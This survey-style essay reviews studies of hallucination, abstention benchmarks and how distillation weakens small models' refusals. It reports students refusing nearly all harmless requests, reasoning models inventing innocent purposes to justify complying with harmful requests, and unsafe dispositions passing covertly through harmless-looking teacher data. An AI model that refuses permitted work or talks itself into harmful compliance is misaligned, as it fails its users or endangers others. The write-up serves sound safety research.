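Suppose a small model would get none of 100 Māori questions right and a larger one would get 50. The small model can abstain perfectly just by declining every question in Māori. The larger model has to tell which 50 answers are right. If it can't, it must either give 50 wrong answers or withhold 50 right ones.

But a model's gaps in knowledge rarely cover a whole subject. Albert Einstein's birthday appears many times in training data, while another person's may appear once, in an obituary. A small model probably knows some famous birthdays and few others, so it is in the same position as the model that knows some Māori. The argument works best for subjects that a small model knows nothing about, which may be a small part of what people ask it.

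OpenAI also writes that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. The paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), supports this in a narrow sense. A model that has no idea when someone's birthday is can be calibrated by giving each day of the year a probability of 1/365. If it picks a date from those probabilities, though, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. To avoid the mistake, it must also learn to say "I don't know" when its probabilities are low, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) adds that training after pretraining often reduces false statements but makes calibration worse.

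Another result in the paper supports the view that small models are at a disadvantage. Kalai and colleagues compare generating an answer with the simpler task of sorting answers into valid and invalid ones. They prove that for a pretrained model

error rate ≥ 2 · opt − V/E − δ

where opt is the lowest error rate that any setting of the model's parameters could reach on the sorting task. V is the largest number of valid answers to any question, E is the smallest number of wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. For birthdays V/E is under 1%, because there are 364 wrong dates. A model that can't represent a distinction has a high opt, so it must make mistakes however much data it sees. Their example is an old type of language model that looks only at the previous two words. It can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind"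 or "his mind", so it gets at least half of such sentences wrong.

A small modern model is far more capable than that, but it may still miss distinctions that a larger one can represent. Factors other than size can also limit a model in this way. DeepSeek-V3, with about 600 billion parameters, miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while the reasoning model R1 counts letters reliably.

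Some errors depend on the data instead. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, whatever its size. These results apply to pretrained models and don't limit what a model can learn about abstaining afterward.

Developers often train models to guess when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Training can greatly change how often a model abstains, even when its knowledge hardly changes. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%.

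### Questions without an answer

The broadest test of abstention, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), found that model size had little effect. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of the questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out something essential, such as a dog's weight when a user asks how much prednisone to give it at 5 milligrams per kilogram. A model abstains if it asks for the missing information, points out the problem or says that it doesn't know. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

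Averaged over all the datasets, Meta's Llama 3.1 models abstained about as often with 70 or 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion. Rates varied widely between datasets, however. Models almost always abstained on a set of questions about unknowable things, but almost never on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. More accurate models abstained more on incomplete mathematics problems but less on questions about events after their training, so accuracy did not reliably predict abstention either.

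The smallest Llama model in this comparison has 8 billion parameters, so the comparison does not show how models with 1 or 3 billion behave. A Llama 3.1 8B model also judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Errors at that rate could hide a modest difference between models.

Training a model to reason had a clearer effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared a 70B student of DeepSeek-R1 and a 32B reasoning model called s1.1 with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The reasoning versions had 24% lower recall on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, which their training had emphasized. When a problem lacked a number, they often invented one. In many responses, they expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. This fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that students of R1 attempted almost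 every factual question.

Both of those models are large, but the researchers saw a similar decline in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Instruction tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, made abstention worse. Huang, Li and colleagues found that Tülu 3's confident errors increased at every stage, so a model can evidently get better at declining unanswerable questions while becoming more overconfident about answerable ones.

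### Questions the model may or may not know

No model should directly answer AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead uses questions that have answers but are hard enough that most models don't know many of them. The benchmark, from Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and another model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

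The overall score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. A separate measure, the hallucination rate, is

wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + abstained)

It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an overall score above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, Grok 4 to about 39% and Haiku to about 22%.

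Larger models generally know more, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall as accuracy rose. Low rates weren't limited to smaller models either, since Llama 3.1 405B also had one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with little knowledge and a low hallucination rate can work well with a search tool, because it is more likely to recognize when it needs to look something up.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from the test, which lowered most models' scores. The leaders still score far higher than those of 2025, when the best result was 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, with 68% right, but its score implies that it gets about 22% wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%.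 Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which, given its score, implies about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate at 4%.

Accuracy and restraint therefore still vary separately among the best models. But these models' sizes aren't public, so the standings can't show the effect of size.

#### How the hallucination rate can mislead

A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another and still give fewer wrong answers. The table shows a hypothetical small model and a large one on the same 1,000 questions.

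| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | 500 |
| Wrong | 200 | 150 |
| Abstained | 600 | 350 |
| Hallucination rate | 25% | 30% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 20% | 15% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 50% | 23% |
| Right minus wrong, as a share of all questions | 0% | 35% |

The small model looks more cautious by the hallucination rate but worse by every other measure. This can happen even if the large model makes no new mistakes. Suppose the large model behaves exactly like the small one, except that it has learned the answers to 300 more questions, of which the small model got 50 wrong and abstained on 250. The large model then has 150 wrong answers and 350 abstentions, as in the table. Its hallucination rate is 30%, compared with the small model's 25%, because most of the new correct answers replaced abstentions.

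The hallucination rate is still useful because it measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. But each model fails on a different set of questions, so a comparison between sizes mixes a change in behavior with a change in the questions. The rate also doesn't account for questions that a model declined but would have answered correctly. A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of 0%, and its overall score of 0 would have ranked it fourth at the launch.

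### Two sizes from the same family

A fairer comparison gives every model the same questions and counts both kinds of mistake. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* with pairs of models from five families, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. One dataset has general questions, some of them unanswerable. The other two come with reading material that sometimes lacks the information needed.

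The researchers used each model's scores for the first token of its response to classify whether it would answer or abstain. They counted the model as answering if the top-scoring token that would open an answer scored at least as high as the top-scoring token that would open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear". This classification matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

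Each table cell gives the smaller model's result first, then the larger model's. The AUC measures how well the strength of the push toward answering separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

| Family and sizes | Answers an unanswerable question | Abstains on an answerable question | Sum of the two rates | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B and 8B | 33.7%, 22.4% | 41.6%, 47.5% | 75.3%, 69.9% | 0.69, 0.78 |
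| Qwen3.5, 4B and 9B | 38.0%, 12.7% | 30.9%, 48.0% | 68.9%, 60.7% | 0.73, 0.80 |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 43.3%, 27.9% | 27.9%, 18.1% | 71.2%, 46.0% | 0.72, 0.85 |
| Phi-4, 4B and 14B | 35.1%, 19.5% | 23.9%, 38.3% | 59.0%, 57.8% | 0.78, 0.83 |
| Ministral 3, 3B and 14B | 25.2%, 38.0% | 32.0%, 11.5% | 57.2%, 49.5% | 0.79, 0.85 |

The smaller model answered more of the unanswerable questions in four of the five families. But in three of those four (Llama, Qwen and Phi), the larger model also abstained more often when it should have answered, so part of its advantage came from abstaining more in general. In the Ministral pair, the larger model answered more readily, which is why it looks worse in the first column and much better in the next.

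As with refusals, a model that abstained at random would have two error rates that add up to 100%. The sum is below that for every model and lower for the larger model in every pair, though only by about one point for Phi. The AUC, which doesn't depend on how readily a model answers, is also higher for the larger model in all five pairs, by 0.05 to 0.13, and in 12 of the 15 combinations of family and dataset. This is fairly good evidence that models of 3 or 4 billion parameters are worse at recognizing unanswerable questions than models of 8 to 14 billion. Some of the difference may come from training, since the 3B Llama, unlike the 8B one, was pruned and distilled.

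#### Information the models don't use

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the components of each model that determine whether it answers. They put adjustable gates on some components and trained the gates to favor answering answerable questions and abstaining on unanswerable ones. A penalty pushed every gate open in one run and shut in another. The components whose gates resisted this push were the ones that affected whether the model answered, and they made up about 5% of all components in the typical model.

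Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. When the researchers multiplied the output of the answering components by 1,000, wrongful abstentions almost disappeared. Doing the same to the abstaining components barely changed how often most models answered unanswerable questions. The pattern appeared in all ten models, so it isn't specific to small ones.

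A small classifier that read the outputs of these components was better than the models' own decisions at predicting which questions were answerable. It raised the average AUC of the five smaller models from 0.74 to 0.84, slightly above the larger models' 0.82 without it. The larger models reached 0.89 with it. A good part of the small models' disadvantage therefore seems to come from failing to act on information they already have. But the study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, the kind of mistake AA-Omniscience measures.

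### Invented concepts

If a concept doesn't exist, every model should decline to explain it. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names to create more than 62,000 such concepts, including "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place.

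Jung and Gonen also call their measure a hallucination rate, but it is the share of all replies in which the model doesn't abstain. None of their questions has a right answer, so their rate, unlike the AA-Omniscience rate, doesn't depend on how much a model knows. They tested models of several sizes on a subset of about 1,000 technical terms and a similar number of names of events, places and works. The table averages their results over the four kinds of question.

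| Model | Invented terms | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.2% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 9.6% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3% | 21.0% |

Qwen3 models improved steadily up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32B model did worse. One possible reason is that a larger model has learned more about the parts of an invented name. It may have learned that levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is a skin condition, and combine these facts into a plausible explanation. This resembles OpenAI's point that partial knowledge makes abstaining harder, but Jung and Gonen didn't test whether it explains their result. The results for the smallest models are evidence against it, since the 1.7B model had presumably learned the least but did worse than the 4B, 8B and 14B models.

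The two Llama models come from different releases. Llama 3.3 70B was also the exception in FAR.AI's study of refusals, so its poor result here may reflect how Meta trained it more than how large it is.

Differences between developers were even larger. On the full benchmark, Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain 73.3% of the time, compared with 33.9% for Mistral 7B, 9.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3 8B also tended to abstain more on common, real concepts, so some of the best results came partly from abstaining more in general.

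Models were also more likely to treat a nonexistent concept as real when the question's wording assumed that it existed. They failed to abstain on 16.2% of questions about whether a concept exists and on 33.4% of questions about what it means. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining replies by hand and found that 11 still contained false claims about related subjects.

PhantomBench, like AbstentionBench, found that reasoning models abstain less. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues found that letting s1.1 reason for longer either lowered its abstention or made no difference. But in PhantomBench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b abstained more often at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, at least in the runs where it finished its answer. Longer reasoning may therefore not reduce abstention by itself.

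### Why the results differ

Nguyen and colleagues found an effect of size and Kirichenko and colleagues found almost none, perhaps because they tested different ranges of size. Nguyen and colleagues compared models of 3 or 4 billion parameters with models of 8 to 14 billion, while Kirichenko and colleagues started at 8 billion. The type of question can't fully explain the difference in results, because AbstentionBench includes all three datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used. Together with Qwen3's improvement from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters in PhantomBench, these results suggest that size helps a model recognize unanswerable questions up to roughly 10 billion parameters and makes little difference after that. A model at the 8-billion limit could then be about as good at this as one of 405 billion, while a model of 1 or 2 billion would be clearly worse.

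This pattern is tentative because the studies also used different measures. Recall and PhantomBench's rate count only failures to abstain, so they improve whenever a model abstains more often, even if it gets no better at telling when it should. This can be misleading. In the Ministral pair, the larger model answered more unanswerable questions but was better at distinguishing them from answerable ones. AbstentionBench might have missed a similar improvement above 8 billion parameters, although Kirichenko and colleagues checked that models seldom abstained when they shouldn't have.

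Unlike the other tests, AA-Omniscience compares models from many developers, whose training varies at least as much as their size, and the questions that count toward its hallucination rate depend on what each model knows. Larger models within a family could therefore be better at recognizing what they don't know, even if the hallucination rate doesn't change with size across all the models tested.

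The tests also require different abilities. Noticing that a question leaves out a dog's weight mostly takes careful reading, whereas noticing that you don't know an obscure fact depends on how well you can judge your own memory. The classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues built for their five smaller models reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.88 on whether a question had an answer, but those in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* did little better than chance at telling two small models' right answers from their wrong ones. The models and methods differ, so this is only a hint that small models find their own errors harder to detect than unanswerable questions.

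In PhantomBench, abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones across eight models (0.78), but much less with abstention on common ones (0.31). If behavior on invented concepts is a good guide to how models handle obscure facts, the smallest models are probably also worse at recognizing what they don't know. But training can outweigh size, because Qwen3 4B abstained on invented concepts far more reliably than Gemma 3 12B.

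## What distillation does to the refusal of harmful requests

A model needs little knowledge to recognize a plainly harmful request, so refusal might survive distillation better than abstention does. This depends on the student's starting point and on what the teacher supplies. A student that already refuses may train on harmless data, on the teacher's own refusals, or on harmless answers from a teacher that no longer refuses reliably. Students of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are harder to classify, because most of their training data is harmless but the teacher's own refusals are weak.

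### Safe students trained on harmless data

Budathoki and colleagues started with small models that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They distilled Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B into Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B. Each student made eight passes over 11,435 examples from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers.

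Each student went through this process twice, once with its chat template and once with the instructions as plain text. The researchers then tested every version with the chat template, as an ordinary app would. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and the version of HarmBench they used has 1,600 prompts covering 320 harmful behaviors. The usefulness score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the wording of a model's answers matches reference answers.

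| Student | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 26.7% | 12.2% | 19.8 |
| Distilled, plain text | 27.4% | 29.8% | 24.8 |
| Distilled, chat template | 30.9% | 39.8% | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 16.0% | 11.6% | 22.4 |
| Distilled, plain text | 19.2% | 14.3% | 23.6 |
| Distilled, chat template | 51.4% | 19.6% | 30.2 |
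| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 36.3% | 17.7% | 22.5 |
| Distilled, plain text | 34.9% | 17.8% | 24.0 |
| Distilled, chat template | 41.0% | 30.8% | 29.0 |

With the chat template, all three students became less safe on both tests, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the test. Gemma's rate rose by 35 points on SORRY-Bench and 8 on HarmBench, while Llama's rose by 4 and 28.

The gain in usefulness is less impressive than it looks. One of the four tests behind the score comes from Dolly, so a student can score higher on it just by writing in Dolly's style. All three students scored slightly lower after distillation with the chat template than before on another test, a set of 80 questions called Vicuna. The paper also doesn't measure false refusals, so the students may simply have become more likely to answer any request.

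Training a student on plain text protects its refusals mainly when people use the chat template. When the SORRY-Bench requests were sent as plain text, the Gemma student trained on plain text carried out 41.0% of them, compared with 19.9% for the original model. For Qwen, the rates were 57.7% and 44.9%. A company that controls its own app can make sure the template is always used, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

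#### Refusal signals inside the students

Budathoki and colleagues also looked for changes inside the students. They averaged a model's internal activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

r = (h_harm − h_safe) / ‖h_harm − h_safe‖

where h_harm and h_safe are the two averages. Researchers call r the refusal direction, because pushing a model's activations along it makes the model refuse more. A cosine similarity of 1 means that a student's direction is the same as the original model's, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

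After distillation with the chat template, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. The distance between harmful and harmless requests along the direction also fell, by about half in Gemma, 30% in Qwen and 9% in Llama. Plain-text distillation left the similarity at 0.97 or higher and changed the distance by less than 7%.

This fits the unsafe answer rates for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama, whose rate on HarmBench more than doubled after plain-text training even though its refusal direction hardly changed. The harmless requests in this analysis also came from Dolly, so part of the shift may be due to the students' familiarity with that dataset.

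In a small follow-up test with 40 harmful requests, the researchers added the original model's refusal direction back into the plain-text students. Unsafe answers fell from 15% to 5% in Llama, from 7.5% to zero in Gemma, and from 12.5% to zero in Qwen. The direction evidently affects refusal, though this test also included no harmless requests.

#### The same training without a teacher

To tell whether the teacher causes the damage, we need to compare distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The paper's main table is unreliable for this comparison because some of its fine-tuning rates seem to be fractions in columns of percentages, and one SORRY-Bench rate differs from the figure elsewhere in the paper. But the SORRY-Bench rates for fine-tuning with the chat template agree across tables. They are 28.7% for Llama, 53.2% for Gemma and 41.7% for Qwen, each within about two points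 of the distilled student's rate.

The teacher made almost no difference on this test. Ordinary fine-tuning with the chat template also raised the rate for Gemma 2 9B from 12% to 46%, so the loss can occur without distillation and in models that aren't very small. Anthropic's claim that illicitly distilled models lack safeguards may well be true of a model trained only on coding answers, but training on human-written coding answers might have had the same effect.

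Budathoki and colleagues changed the teacher's and the student's templates separately and concluded that the student's template is the main cause of the damage.

| Where the chat template was used | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27.4% | 29.8% | 19.2% | 14.3% |
| Student only | 28.3% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 12.8% |
| Teacher only | 26.4% | 11.4% | 16.9% | 12.5% |
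| Both | 30.9% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 19.6% |

The student's template does not appear to be the main cause, because using it for the student alone leaves the rates close to the original models'. Three of those four rates are lower than when neither model used the template. In every column, the highest rate comes from using it for both models.

This is puzzling, because half of the loss in the student-only condition is ordinary fine-tuning with the chat template, which brought Gemma's rate to 53% on its own. Perhaps the mismatched teacher kept the student from learning much, but the paper gives no usefulness scores for the mixed conditions that could test this. Llama's HarmBench results also vary a lot with details of the method. When the teacher's part of the loss was the reverse KL divergence, Llama's rate was 12.6% after plain-text training and 26.6% with the chat template, compared with 29.8%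 and 39.8% in the main experiment.

### Students trained on a teacher's refusals

If harmless data weakens refusal, a developer could try adding the teacher's refusals. In the multilingual study mentioned earlier, Zhang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned students on o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. Four of those languages were in the training data. o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the harmful prompts.

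The main result was an increase of 16.6 points for Gemma 2 2B, 2.6 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama 3 8B. The table uses averages over repeated runs where the paper includes them. The last column shows students trained only on simple refusals.

| Student | Before | All of o1-mini's replies | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 19.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 5.9% |
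| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.8% | 11.6% | – |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.2% | 11.6% | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 7.7% | – |

Llama 3 8B did not get worse over four runs, but the models with 12 to 14 billion parameters did, although the change in Qwen3-14B is small enough to be due to chance. So the problem isn't confined to small models, and larger Llama and Gemma models also got worse.

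Some of Qwen3-8B's increase in unsafe replies came from better language skills. Before training, the model looked safer in Swahili than it was because 87% of its replies were irrelevant or garbled. After training, about 10% fewer replies were irrelevant or garbled, and unsafe replies rose by a similar amount.

A judge model classified only 57% of o1-mini's safe replies as simple refusals. It classified another 33% as borderline, meaning that they discussed a sensitive subject at some length without giving anything harmful. For example, when asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini explained why his policies cannot be separated from his crimes. The distilled Gemma model instead listed ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time. It had learned to discuss the subject in o1-mini's measured tone without learning what o1-mini would leave out.

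Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally, but Gemma was still more than twice as unsafe as its original version. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the borderline replies. But the filter also removed the remaining 10% of replies, a category that includes harmful answers, and cut the training data by 43%. Either change could account for some of the improvement.

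The students may also have learned to refuse too much, but the researchers didn't test this. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-0.6B, trained to refuse immediately without reasoning, refused 83.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which resemble unsafe ones.

Training on safe answers can fail even more badly. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) fine-tuned two students on safety data from a public dataset. Unsafe answers on HarmBench rose from 21% to 60% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 9% to about 65% for IBM's Granite 4.1 8B. Direct preference optimization on matched prompts cut the same rates to 7% and 0.5%.

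#### When the student writes the answers

On-policy distillation has worked better. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled SafeLM-1.7B, a small model pretrained partly on safety material, into SmolLM2-1.7B, its counterpart with standard pretraining. The prompts came from SafeLM's safety pretraining data.

The researchers then gave the distilled student and an undistilled copy the same ordinary safety training, then fine-tuned both on mathematics problems. The mathematics fine-tuning raised the unsafe answer rate by 5.0 points in the distilled student and 11.6 points in the undistilled copy. The same teacher also improved Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. According to Shang and colleagues, the distillation works only if the student writes the answers. A likely reason is that the teacher can then correct the student at the point where it starts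 to comply, and the teacher's own refusals never contain such a point.

A student can learn to refuse harmful requests even from a teacher that also refuses harmless ones. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its on-policy students did not learn to do the same.

How often the student refuses depends on the choice of loss, though. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B. The teacher refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests, but the student refused nearly all of them when the loss treated each answer as a whole instead of token by token.

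They explain this with a proof about what the student is really aiming for. At each position, the whole-answer loss pushes the student toward an altered version of the teacher's probabilities:

target(v) ∝ teacher(v) · e^(−D(v))

where v is a possible next token and D(v) is the KL divergence between student and teacher over the rest of the answer after v. The loss therefore favors tokens after which the two models agree, even if the teacher would rarely choose them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so a small student can probably match the rest of a refusal much more easily than the rest of a full answer.

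Suppose the teacher starts with a refusal 17.5% of the time. After a refusal the models' predictions match exactly, so D is 0, and after the start of a real answer D is 5. The weights are then 0.175 for refusing and 0.825 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.006, for answering, which makes the student's target refusal rate 97%. An average difference of only 0.01 per token over 500 tokens is enough to give a D of 5. Token-by-token losses do not include D, and students trained with them did not have this problem.

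### Teachers with weakened refusal

A teacher might also make a student less likely to refuse harmful requests through answers that look entirely harmless. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened the refusals of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B to different degrees by altering the models' internal signals, and had each version answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same models on the answers, and trained a control student on answers from the unaltered teacher.

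The table shows the number of unsafe answers to 100 harmful prompts.

| Weakening of the teacher | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues define the transfer ratio as the student's increase over the control student, divided by the teacher's increase over the original teacher. For the most weakened Qwen teacher, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. Qwen's ratio rose steadily from 0.32 to 0.61 as the teacher was weakened further. Llama's ratio stayed near zero until the teacher was carrying out almost every harmful request, then jumped to 0.25 and finally reached 0.32.

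With 100 prompts, sampling error is up to 10 points either way, so the mildly weakened Qwen teacher may have passed on nothing. The larger increases are well beyond chance. Still, one automated judge rated all the answers, and 19% of the most weakened Llama teacher's outputs were broken text. The study also had no randomly altered teacher for comparison, so some of the transfer could come from altering the teacher in any way.

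After training, the control students refused harmful requests almost as often as before, unlike the students that Budathoki and colleagues trained on Dolly. This may be because the control students trained on answers in their own model's style, which changed them less. They also trained on far fewer examples, with three passes over the data instead of eight.

The teacher and student were the same model in this experiment, and earlier research suggested that hidden transfer works poorly between different models. Tang and Yen found that it can work even across model families. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people when making workplace decisions, and another to avoid it. Both copies then answered ordinary science and knowledge questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all their teachers had answered correctly.

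The students then took a test in which an agent must choose between pursuing its goal and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harm 58.7% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. For Granite 4.1 8B, the rates were 51.5% and 28.1%. The effect also appeared in on-policy distillation, which never shows the students the teachers' text, but the gaps were only 7 and 9 points. With teachers based on Mistral Small 24B, the effect was weaker, and Granite showed little difference.

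The students' refusals did not differ consistently between teachers. The two teachers were about equally likely to refuse, with unsafe answer rates of 5.5% and 5.0% on HarmBench, so this result doesn't rule out refusal transferring between families. Nobody has yet combined the two designs by giving a student from another family a teacher with badly weakened refusal.

Filtering the data for harmful content wouldn't solve the problem, since Tang and Yen's data contained no harmful requests or refusals. Much of the effect came from the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of the training loss shrank the gap between the students by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. Neither having another model paraphrase the answers nor later preference training removed the gap.

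*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found a similar effect in agents. Unsafe behavior rose by 34.3 points in one setting and 20.0 in another, even though the data was filtered. The results varied greatly between training runs. The risk to developers is greatest when the teacher is a model of unknown origin, such as one of the thousands of open models with their refusals removed.

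### Students of reasoning models

Many popular small models were trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, which doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 gave harmful answers to many requests about weapons, cybercrime and misinformation, and was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3 in some categories. Models distilled from R1 could therefore become less likely to refuse because of their harmless training data, R1's own weak refusals, or both.

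*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 clearly harmful requests, without jailbreaks. The original models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. An answer could count as unsafe with a harmfulness score of just 2 out of 5, but this strict threshold can't explain such a large difference, because the same judge scored both groups of models.

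When asked directly, the models still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. Many justified complying by inventing an innocent purpose, such as a security test that the user had never mentioned. This is evidence against the idea that small models comply mainly because they don't understand a request.

This behavior also isn't specific to distillation. Models that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, with no teacher's answers, showed it too, as did s1.1, which was trained on just 1,000 reasoning examples.

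China Unicom researchers Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) found a smaller and more mixed effect in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. They compared DeepSeek's six distilled models with instruction-tuned versions of the models they were built on. On multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content, four of the distilled models scored 4 to 10 points lower, while the 1.5B and 8B models scored higher. When the models responded to risky requests, the average refusal rate fell only slightly with distillation, from 60.7% to 59.4%. Harmful answers fell from 15.8% to 7.1% at 1.5B, from 7.1% to 3.0% at 7B, and from 3.7% to 3.0% at 8B, but rose from zero to about 1% at 14B and 32B.

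The 1.5B and 7B comparison models were mathematics specialists with weak safety, which left room for improvement. The comparison is also flawed because DeepSeek lists plain pretrained models, not instruction-tuned ones, as the starting points for all but the largest student. Those students had no refusal training for distillation to remove. The same problem affects any before-and-after comparison of R1's five smaller students. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled R1 model was less safe than its original on every test, and this finding has the same problem if the model was one of those five.

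The s1.1 models don't have this problem, because their developers started from instruction-tuned Qwen models that already refused. Yong and Bach retrained the 7B version with 50 examples of reasoning about safety added to its 1,000 reasoning examples. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and was no worse at mathematics and science. In about 37% of its safe answers, the reasoning included an excuse to comply, but the model refused anyway.

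## Whether refusal improves with size and capability among small models

Training on a teacher's answers can weaken a small model's refusals, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, including in larger models. The experiments showing this do not establish whether size itself affects refusal. After identical safety training, a model with 1 billion parameters might refuse as reliably as one with 70 billion, or it might fail more often because it interprets requests less accurately.

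### Correlating safety with capability

One approach is to compare a safety score with a capability score across many models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out a general method. They built a table with one row for each of 26 chat models and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is

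sᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this single number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the table.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and again by a safety benchmark, whose scores they flipped where necessary so that higher meant safer. The Spearman correlation compares the two rankings. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

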